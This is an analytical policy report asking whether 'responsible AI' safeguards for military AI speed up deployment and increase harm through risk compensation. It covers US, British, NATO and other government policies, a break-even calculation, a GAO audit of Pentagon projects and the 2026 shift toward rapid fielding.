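# Do Safety Features Speed Up the Deployment of Military AI?

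## The claim, its key terms and how to test it

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, plan operations, steer vehicles, recommend targets and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Governments and companies usually present it with principles, tests, limits and human checks meant to keep it reliable, lawful and accountable. Defence ministries call these measures "responsible AI", and governments and companies often add that they let armed forces adopt the technology sooner. When the Pentagon issued its responsible AI plan in 2022, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that it would help remove hesitancy and that it "enables us to move faster", according to SOFREP's *Flexibility and Trust at the Center of Pentagon's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The British defence ministry has described its own principles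 as enabling rather than constraining.

Such remarks have two possible readings. Hicks may simply have been describing good engineering, since people adopt tools faster when the tools work. Or the promise of safety may weaken objections from legislators, soldiers and the public, so that armed forces field more AI and use it more, and the added use does more damage than the safety measures prevent. This second reading is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protective measure makes an activity safer or makes it seem so. Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car-safety rules made the idea famous. Moral hazard, a related idea, means taking more risk because somebody else bears the harm, as when a government sends machines into a fight and most of the people killed are on the other side.

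### Safeguards, and the resistance they might lower

"Safeguard" here means anything that someone presents as making a military system safer or more lawful. The word covers things as different as technical features, rules of use and human review. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, since revised, included a technical requirement that certain armed unmanned systems be designed not to pick new targets after losing their radio link. The directive also set rules of use. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack, but not to select people as targets. Human review means that a person must approve, or be able to stop, what a machine recommends or does. The Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Katie Livingstone for a 2026 Air Force Times article all leave the final decision to strike with an operator.

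Ethical principles are looser. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, recommended in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* that Pentagon AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is fairly concrete because it requires a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. "Responsible" is much harder to test. In PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman worried about "ethics-washing". Certificates are the least developed kind. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues suggest in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a maker with a certificate from a recognised body will usually present a lower risk, but they note that comprehensive regulation of these weapons does not exist.

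A political barrier is resistance that can delay or stop deployment or the use of force. It can come from company staff. In 2018, protests inside Google led the firm to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used algorithms to interpret aerial images. Resistance can also come from the armed forces. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a trial of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. A military lawyer can object that a weapon's effects are too unpredictable to be legal, and an allied government can refuse to operate alongside a system it distrusts. Hicks was thinking of allies when she defended the 2022 plan. MeriTalk reported an earlier memo in which she also hoped that trusted AI would build confidence among "warfighters, and the American public".

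Lawmakers sometimes impose safety conditions on military AI while also encouraging its use. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules requiring that operators be able to supervise and halt autonomous weapons, and that the weapons have fail-safes, keep records of how they selected targets, and undergo testing under realistic conditions. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). We can't tell from the text alone whether the fail-safes made the committee more willing to encourage use or would have been included anyway.

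### Weapons that choose targets and software that suggests them

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and could override it. Diplomats negotiating in Geneva have provisionally agreed on similar wording, and they add that a system still counts if a human sets the target's parameters in advance (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, 2025).

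Such weapons can be old or simple. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, counts landmines among them, along with the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that armed forces currently use these weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. It also warns of a recent trend towards loosening those limits.

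A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Maven programme, merges satellite images, drone video and radar data, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, argue that these systems differ from autonomous weapons mainly in how they can lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher, it can fire at the bus. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nothing happens until a person acts on it. In practice this difference can shrink, because a hurried officer may come to approve whatever the system proposes, and the required human review then catches few mistakes.

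In this report, "deployment" means putting a system into service, which is a different decision from using it in a particular operation. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, distinguish three stages of military action: starting an operation, choosing targets within it, and firing a specific weapon. A safeguard might speed up a purchase without affecting any of these stages. It might also lead commanders to approve more targets in a war that would have happened anyway, which is different from making the war more likely.

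### Four claims that need different evidence

The suspicion that safeguards speed up military AI and end up doing harm breaks down into four claims:

1. Officials and companies offer safety as a reason for speed.
2. That offer causes earlier or wider deployment.
3. Deployment causes more force or escalation, meaning a rise in the intensity, scope or stakes of a conflict, including the step from peace to force.
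4. The extra use does more harm than the safeguard prevents.

Speeches and policy papers are enough to show that officials offer safety as a reason for speed, but they need close reading. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, told US senators that the Pentagon must "accelerate—not slow—its adoption of responsible AI". She used "responsible" to describe the AI she wanted adopted quickly, but the reason she gave for speed was the danger of losing military superiority to China.

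To show that offering a safeguard changed anything, we need a comparison, such as one between similar programmes with and without it. Testimony is weaker evidence. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2020 that the new ethical principles were helping to win back the technology industry. He was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in saying so. PBS noted in the same report that other companies had already taken Google's place on Maven, so at least part of the industry's reluctance had eased before the principles existed.

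Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) link deployment to the use of force. They argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the human toll of waging war and so makes war politically easier. If they are right, the effect comes from the absence of soldiers, and a robot with no safeguards would have the same effect. Blaming the safeguard also requires showing that the robot would not have been deployed without it.

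Sceptics doubt that the effect is large. A contributor to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that states go to war over national interest, and that any moral hazard from more precise weapons is small compared with the harm they avoid. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, on the same forum, points out that critics must show that total casualties rise, not just that war has become easier to wage. It concedes that it cannot show that casualties would fall.

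### The break-even increase

The question of total harm has a simple arithmetical core. Expected harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use. Suppose a safeguard cuts harm per use by a fraction *s*, and use then grows by a fraction *g*. The new total, as a multiple of the old one, is (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*). Harm rises only when that product exceeds 1. Solving for *g* gives the break-even increase, the growth in use at which the safeguard's benefit exactly disappears:

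*g* = *s* / (1 − *s*)

If 100 strikes kill one civilian each on average, a safeguard with *s* = 0.4 reduces the deaths from 100 to 60. Strikes would then have to increase by about 67 per cent, to roughly 167, for deaths to return to 100. With *s* = 0.9, the first 100 strikes kill ten civilians, and strikes would have to increase to 1,000 to cancel the gain. The benefit of a modest safeguard is therefore much easier to cancel than that of an excellent one.

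If use grows by less than the break-even amount, the extra use cancels only part of the safeguard's benefit. The offset is the share of the benefit lost, which equals actual growth divided by break-even growth. Above 100 per cent, the safeguard does net harm. Suppose *s* = 0.4 and 100 people would have died without the safeguard. With no growth in strikes, 60 would die and the safeguard would save 40 lives. If strikes rise by 30 per cent, 78 die and it saves only 22, an offset of 45 per cent. The safeguard would then still have done net good, even if officials had promoted the system as safer, deployed it early because of that promotion and used more force as a result.

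Commanders may also lose the benefit of a safer weapon by using it in riskier places. If they move the strikes in the example closer to towns and each one becomes a quarter more dangerous, the break-even increase drops from 67 to 33 per cent. Conversely, extra uses may replace something worse. If strikes with the safer weapon double to 200, they kill 120 people, compared with 100 before. But if the additional 100 strikes replaced artillery fire that would also have killed one civilian each time, there would have been 200 deaths without the safer weapon, so harm has fallen by 40 per cent. Counting only the uses of the new system misses this reduction. The formula also leaves out wars that would otherwise not have started, whose deaths belong in the total however few people each strike killed.

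The harder problem is that the people making the decision don't observe *s* directly. They rely on an advertised figure, but the harm depends on the real one. Suppose a supplier advertises a 90 per cent reduction, the true reduction is 40 per cent, and commanders respond by tripling the number of strikes. According to the advertised figure, deaths fall from 100 to 30, but they actually rise to 180. Any growth in strikes between 67 and 900 per cent would likewise appear to reduce deaths while increasing them.

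Gaps of this size do occur, at least in testing. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, describes an experimental program trained to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but rated its confidence at 90 per cent. A planner who trusted that score would have expected about ten errors in a hundred identifications and got about 75. This was a trial, and the 90 per cent was the program's own score, not a supplier's promise, so the example shows how the gap can arise but not how often it occurs on the battlefield. A single accuracy figure could also hide how much performance varies with conditions. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the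 time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) suspect that the gap comes from the vocabulary itself. They argue that AI developers have adopted terms such as "safety case" (originally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) without the engineering standards that once backed them, in a way that favours faster military adoption. If so, the advertised *s* will tend to be too high.

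### Telling a good reason from a pretext

Haste is not suspicious in itself, because a safer system deserves earlier adoption. If a new targeting aid would spare civilians, each month of delay means avoidable deaths, and an official who uses that fact to hurry a purchase is doing the job properly. The Belfer Center describes applications that look for passing civilians or the markings on humanitarian sites, and warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect a risk. Even the ICRC, which wants new treaty limits on autonomous weapons, accepts that decision-support systems may reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use them properly. It is less hopeful about the record so far. Its *Frequently asked questions* states that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians. It is also possible that safeguards mostly hold deployment back, through failed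 tests, refused approvals and narrow permissions.

Both readings are therefore consistent with a system with safeguards entering service quickly, but they predict different causes of that speed. If real safety drives adoption, deployment should accelerate after good test results and stall after bad ones, and some programmes should fail review and never be approved. If the safeguard works mainly as a political argument, deployment should accelerate when officials announce it, before anyone has measured its effects, and bad results should make little difference.

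How commanders use a weapon after deployment is also informative. A commander who values a weapon because its makers proved it safe in empty desert has a reason to keep it there. If the permitted targets and places widen without further testing, people are relying on the original assurance for uses that nobody checked. It would also help to know who dropped their objections and why. An engineer may have stopped objecting after reading the error rates, and a legislator after reading the word "responsible", but only the engineer was responding to evidence about safety.

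The strongest test would be to watch what happens when a government removes safeguards. If the safeguards had been winning consent, removing them should revive resistance and slow deployment. If deployment continues just as fast, either the safeguards weren't winning consent or the government has found another way past the objectors. The second explanation is plausible. In a January 2026 memo quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, which is a way to speed up deployment without promising safety.

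## What defence ministries' AI principles say about speed

American officials had argued for several years that good rules would help the armed forces adopt AI sooner, but Hegseth's memo departed from that argument. Allied governments made the same argument. Their policy papers show how officials presented safety as a reason to adopt AI faster, and whose resistance they had in mind.

### From five adjectives to a work plan

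In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted the five principles that the Defense Innovation Board had recommended. They cover AI in and out of combat and are very general. "Traceable", for example, roughly means that staff should understand how a system works and that its makers should use methods and data that others can audit. An official buying a drone cannot tell from this how much testing is enough or who may refuse the purchase. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the principles "not quite sufficient" for developing, buying and operating AI.

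Hicks tried to fill the gap with a memo in May 2021 that sorted the work into six tenets: governance, "warfighter trust", product development and purchasing, requirements validation, a wider network of partners, and the workforce. The 2022 plan set out specific lines of work under each. For "warfighter trust", the Pentagon was to train soldiers and build a testing regime that would monitor systems in use and measure how confident their algorithms are, so that soldiers' trust would rest on test results.

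According to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022), Hicks wanted to win over soldiers, users, international partners and the public. The memo and the plan were orders inside one department, so they bound its staff only as long as its leaders chose to enforce them, and outsiders had no way to do so.

When Hicks launched a 2023 strategy for faster AI adoption, she said the main reason for integrating AI "responsibly and at speed" was that "it improves our decision advantage", Defense and Munitions reported. She treated responsibility as part of how to adopt AI rather than as the main reason to adopt it.

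### Clear rules as a cure for hesitation

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave the fullest American version of the argument in a speech to officers in October 2024 (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). He said that "uncertainty breeds caution": people who doubt that a system is safe and reliable are slower to try it. He thought the United States could not accept that delay, and said that ensuring security and trustworthiness would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down".

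The speech launched a set of presidential orders, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In it, Biden warned that the country would lose ground to its competitors unless it acted with "responsible speed". He told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their legal, privacy and compliance rules to enable effective and responsible use of AI. He told every agency using AI on national security systems to "accelerate responsible approval" of it. Procurement officials had to propose ways of buying AI faster while keeping checks on safety, and the new risk-management rules had to be "designed to enable innovation". These orders did bind the agencies, although a later president could withdraw them. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* says the memorandum's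 main stated aim is to make policy clear and give agencies specific tasks.

In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before, officials explained how clear rules were supposed to speed up adoption. A companion framework would ban agencies from some uses of AI, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech or removing the human from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. One official said that such bans would "actually accelerate experimentation and adoption". The official called this a paradox and said the government had already observed that agencies tend to try less when they don't know what the law and policy allow.

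Written limits could plausibly speed up approval. For example, a lawyer at an intelligence agency might have to approve software that summarises intercepted messages. If nobody has written down the limits, the lawyer's safest choice is to wait, because the lawyer will be blamed for a bad approval but nobody will notice a delay. Once there is a list of banned uses that doesn't include summaries, approving the same software becomes much less risky for the lawyer.

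In the break-even calculation, a rule that settles what is legal but leaves harm per use unchanged has an *s* of zero. Its break-even increase is also zero, so any extra use adds to the total harm unless it replaces something worse. The bans may still do good by preventing some very dangerous uses, but they speed up deployment by implying that all other uses are permitted, which doesn't make those uses safer.

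Sullivan's argument does not separate legal doubt from doubt about whether a system works. A government can end legal doubt by publishing a rule, but it can only find out whether a system works by testing it, and the tests may show that the doubters were right. The Biden administration ordered testing, some of it classified. When a Defense One reporter on the press call raised the high false-positive rates of commercial AI tools, White House officials pointed to the process for accrediting systems, pilot projects and legal review. These are reasonable places to catch errors, but they don't yet show how many errors there are.

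Sullivan also cited the early railways, where he said safety standards let trains run faster by increasing "certainty, confidence, and compatibility". The comparison supports both sides, since a railway that gets better brakes and then raises its speeds loses some of the safety it gained. It doesn't show how much of that gain an army would lose.

### Britain's promise to enable

The UK Ministry of Defence was franker about its priorities. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), it undertook to "enable – rather than constrain" the delivery of AI tools. It also warned that losing the trust of its personnel, allies and private-sector partners could mean slower innovation, fewer chances to collaborate and less public consent.

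The policy compares AI to electricity. Planners of a large military system decide what they want and deal with electrical hazards during design, manufacture and use, rather than first debating whether anything electrical can be safe. The ministry wanted to treat AI in the same way, and feared that early limits would be "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". This concern has some merit, because an early ban would also stop projects that good design could have made safe. The drawback is that the hard safety questions come up later, when a project has a budget, a staff and a senior officer who wants it finished. The ministry accepted that some concepts might prove impossible to deliver responsibly, but preferred to find that out during the work.

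It did set one limit in advance: Britain would not develop weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That can mean a person supervising in real time, or a person who set the system's operating limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a human can react.

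Five principles accompany the policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, helped to draft them after consulting more than 100 experts and other interested parties. The centre's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) cautioned that principles and policies would not be enough unless the whole organisation put them into practice. The UK Ministry of Defence also set up an ethics panel with no decision-making power. The ministry disclosed that the panel had played no part in its policies on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety, the two subjects on which outsiders might most have wanted an independent opinion.

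In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published enforceable requirements in an internal directive, JSP 936, titled *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Teams must assess ethical risks at the start of a project and again when it changes materially. They must also define the conditions in which the AI is meant to operate and show that it performs well enough in them. Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and give the ministry's leadership an annual statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

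The directive also requires more senior approval for higher risks. The organisation running a project can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks need ministry-level oversight, for instance from a joint committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary (a very senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. These ratings refer to residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are "in place and working as intended".

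That last rule links safeguards directly to speed. Suppose a team builds a targeting aid whose risk would be severe without any checks. The team adds human review and judges the remaining risk to be moderate. The decision then moves from the second permanent secretary to the team's own organisation, which will probably be quicker. This is sensible if the review catches most errors, since top officials can't examine everything. But if hurried officers approve whatever the software proposes, the team has obtained lighter scrutiny with a safeguard that hardly works. The ministry singles out AI with "kinetic effects", such as weapons, for special attention, but whether such a project goes to the top still depends on its rating. The directive does not indicate how often teams have overrated their own controls.

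A cover note to the directive says the idea that ethics is a barrier to innovation "could not be further from the truth". Six months earlier, however, the ministry's ethics panel had heard that "Responsible AI is not free" because the ministry has to pay for training, skills and technical assurance, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). Both statements can be true if early spending prevents later failures, but that is a forecast about particular projects and could be wrong for many of them.

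The directive's compulsory requirements are flexible too. The UK Ministry of Defence called the directive an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot comply may adapt the requirements, provided it assesses and manages the added risk.

### Trust between allies, and two other approaches

NATO adopted six principles in its October 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. In the strategy, the alliance also set out to "accelerate and mainstream AI adoption" and to help its members' forces work together. The barrier here is that allies may doubt each other's AI systems. If a Dutch commander receives a target list from another country's software, Dutch lawyers will want to know how that country tested the software. Common principles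 give them an agreed list of questions to ask, but they still need the other country's answers. Member governments remain responsible for applying the principles at home.

NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022. The board's first task was to write a certification standard to help companies and institutions check new projects against international law and the alliance's values. It aimed to finish by the end of 2023. When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it still listed an alliance-wide arrangement for testing and validating AI among the outcomes it hoped for.

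A certificate that every member accepted would be an unusually clear example of a safeguard that speeds deployment, because a second country could skip checks that the first had already done. Skipping them is justified if both countries use the system in similar conditions, but the certificate could make a buyer less likely to ask whether they do.

Australian defence scientists stated the dilemma more evenly than Sullivan or the British ministry. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), a non-binding research report, Devitt, Gan and colleagues warned that slow adoption could leave the armed forces at a disadvantage and that premature adoption could cause inadvertent harm. They gave project teams a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger programmes, a template for a formal legal and ethical plan. They saw the barrier to adoption mostly as the late discovery of problems that a team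 could have fixed early.

India published a framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI in October 2024, based on reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, stressed that the systems had to work as intended and withstand enemy attack. Trust in this military sense has little to do with gaining public support. The framework gives developers and evaluators criteria to use, so it is closer to an engineering guide than to a law.

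### Voluntary declarations and the stalled treaty

Governments have made similar promises to each other. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries endorsed. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. Countries that endorse this non-binding declaration undertake to review the legality of their systems, test them, train their users and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Sullivan said in October 2024 that more than 50 countries had endorsed it.

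Many governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons instead, and critics suspect that voluntary promises have taken its place. The press call offers some support for that suspicion. A reporter asked whether the United States would sign up to a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, the UN secretary-general's target. White House officials described their new framework, the Political Declaration and the Pentagon's existing directive, but never said whether they would consider a ban. Britain's 2022 policy also favoured "norms of use" over a treaty that might hold back technical progress.

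In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to review it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The conference agreed to two more years of work on an "instrument" but put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Red Cross regretted the result, while the Swiss chair called it a "significant step forward".

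I doubt the voluntary promises caused this outcome. Talks on autonomous weapons had gone on for about a decade without producing a treaty before the Political Declaration existed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Russia had its own reasons for refusing and needed no voluntary alternative. Austria and Belgium endorsed the declaration and still led the push for a treaty three years later.

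It was still useful to Washington, which could answer a question about a ban by listing its commitments, whether or not it kept them up. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed the declaration, and that the United States and China did not. Nine months later, American diplomats in Geneva were recommending voluntary norms as the better course.

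The newest promises are even less specific. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Neither country has said what would count as breaking it.

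### Do principles legitimise what they describe?

Ethics-washing, which worried Suchman, means adopting ethical language that improves an institution's reputation without changing its conduct. The most careful version of the charge comes from outside the military. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require officials to supervise the software their agencies use, for example in courts and welfare offices.

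Green cites evidence that people are bad at this kind of supervision. They often defer to the software when it is wrong, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. Green then argues that if the supervision doesn't work, a policy requiring it gives agencies and the public a false sense of security, so agencies can adopt flawed software that they might otherwise have had to reject. The policy also shifts the blame for errors from the people who bought and built the system to the clerk who was supposed to catch those errors. Green proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

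The argument depends on its first step, because if soldiers do catch most of a system's errors, requiring them to check is a real safeguard and the reassurance is deserved. Green's evidence comes from civilian settings. Military operators may be better trained than a welfare clerk, but they have far less time in combat. Governments know about the problem. The White House memorandum lists over-reliance on AI, or "automation bias", among the risks that agencies must manage. But knowing about a bias does not remove it, and British policy relies heavily on human involvement as its guarantee.

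The UK Ministry of Defence directive partly matches Green's remedy. For AI components with major risks or worse, it recommends but does not require that teams record why they chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level. The public has no part in this process.

Defenders of principles can fairly reply that doubt about the law can also do harm, by keeping useful and humane tools out of service while officials wait for guidance. They can also fairly say that written rules help people who want to say no. The British directive requires organisations to create a culture in which staff of any rank feel safe to discuss problems with a system. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the people in charge must halt the system safely until they can manage the risk. An engineer who thinks a drone is misreading its surroundings can therefore cite a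 compulsory rule to a superior, which is much stronger than a private misgiving. The five adjectives that the United States adopted as principles in 2020 would have given the same engineer far less support.

The charge of ethics-washing is most persuasive against short lists of virtues, which almost any project can claim to satisfy, and against voluntary declarations that governments can drop without penalty. It is weaker against JSP 936, because a named officer has to provide evidence and a team can clearly fail to comply. Even under JSP 936, the right to object protects civilians only if some objections succeed.

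Officials have argued that safeguards bring speed, and the British approval rules include a way they could, but neither shows that they have. On the press call, officials named no programme that had moved faster because of a rule, and the British directive does not record how many projects its reviewers later delayed, narrowed or refused. The annual statements of assurance might provide that evidence if the ministry published them alongside its refusals and the dates on which systems entered service.

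## Audits of the safeguards and the American policy change of 2025–2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked whether the Pentagon's project teams build the safeguards that the Pentagon promises. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the review in 2024. GAO published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), on 14 October 2026, nine months after Hegseth had changed the policy under review.

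### Ten officials on ten projects

GAO surveyed ten officials who were each helping to build a different AI system, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Among other tasks, the systems identify targets on the battlefield, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. The officials' answers included these:

- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
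- Four said the requirements for their project were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets, the six headings under which Hicks had organised the work in 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Most of the teams had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage.

GAO's survey covered ten projects, fewer than 3 per cent of the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. It asked ten parts of the department about one project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Choosing projects this way helps show their variety but gives a poor estimate of how common a problem is. The six reports of risk are not clearly bad news, because safety reviews are meant to find risks. The other four systems may be safer, or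 their teams may not have looked as hard.

The four projects with misaligned requirements are more worrying. Requirements list in writing what a system must do, and contractors build to that list. If it leaves out a way to track errors in the field, the contractor has no duty to supply one. EconoTimes words the finding more strongly than NPR, reporting that no requirements in these four cases matched the tenets. In either version, a department with a responsible AI policy can still have a system whose specification includes little or none of that policy.

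If promised safeguards are missing, use can grow less before the extra harm cancels their benefit. Suppose ten equally dangerous and equally busy systems each come with a promised 40 per cent cut in harm. Use could then grow by 67 per cent before the benefit disappeared. If four of the systems lack the safeguard, the average cut is 24 per cent and the break-even increase falls to about 32 per cent. An official who relied on the promise would overestimate the safe amount of growth by a factor of about two. These numbers are invented, and a project can be safe without matching the tenets.

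The tenets had little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the 2021 document was a memo and "not a department instruction". The Pentagon also had few people to help teams apply it. It authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. GAO judged the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest, although officials had said that more access to such expertise would help them.

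The Responsible AI Working Council, the armed services' main forum for sharing these problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Air Force officials told GAO that they had struggled to learn from other parts of the department while setting up their own rules. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, though only eight days had passed.

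The council stopped meeting in late 2024, so the neglect began under the Biden administration, which had made the strongest case for safeguards. In the same months, Sullivan was telling officers that trustworthy AI would let them move faster.

GAO makes the same argument, and Pentagon officials told its auditors that the division was meant to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. With only three of its ten posts filled, the division probably did little of this for the whole department. Most of the growth to 378 uses probably had other causes. The label may still have reassured people outside the projects, such as legislators and allies, who could not see how little work was behind it.

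### A smaller testing office

Commanders depend on testers to learn a weapon's real error rate, and the Pentagon has been cutting some of the most independent ones. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The office is separate from the services that buy the weapons. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, roughly half its previous strength, saying some of its work was redundant. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's next full budget request, for 2027, proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds.

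Despite the cuts to the central office, the services still run their own tests. But a service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to interpret a doubtful result favourably. The central office has fewer such reasons, so its testers are among the more likely to discover that an advertised 90 per cent reduction in harm is really 40 per cent. Hegseth ordered the cuts to testing staff months before he changed the AI strategy and its language.

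### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed three memoranda on AI, data and innovation and promoted them in a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, ordered all parts of the department to become "AI-first".

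Hegseth required seven leading projects to give users a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning every step up to the strike itself. The Pentagon's AI office would rank other projects by speed and impact each month. It also had to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. That leaves the Pentagon little time to test a model before the next one arrives.

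Earlier officials had said that safety would bring speed, but Hegseth argued that the United States had to accept some danger to move quickly, because the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Among AI researchers, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word or say how much misalignment would be unacceptable, so his phrase could cover both a system that formats a spreadsheet badly and one that misreads an order to hold fire.

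The strategy also created a way to overrule objectors. Hegseth listed "blockers" that staff must eliminate when they hinder rapid fielding, including rules on data sharing and hiring, the process for authorising software to run on military networks, and "test and evaluation and certification". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The tenets and the directive on autonomous weapons are department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of them.

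The under secretary for research and engineering runs this board. Since August 2025 the same official has supervised the AI office, which oversees responsible AI and previously reported to the deputy secretary. One person is therefore responsible both for the safeguards and for removing whatever slows deployment. An honest official could do both jobs well, but nobody in this arrangement has the sole duty of arguing for caution.

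Hegseth kept the phrase "responsible AI" but changed what it covered. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the Department of War barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, which stop suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. The section does not mention testing, civilian harm or human review.

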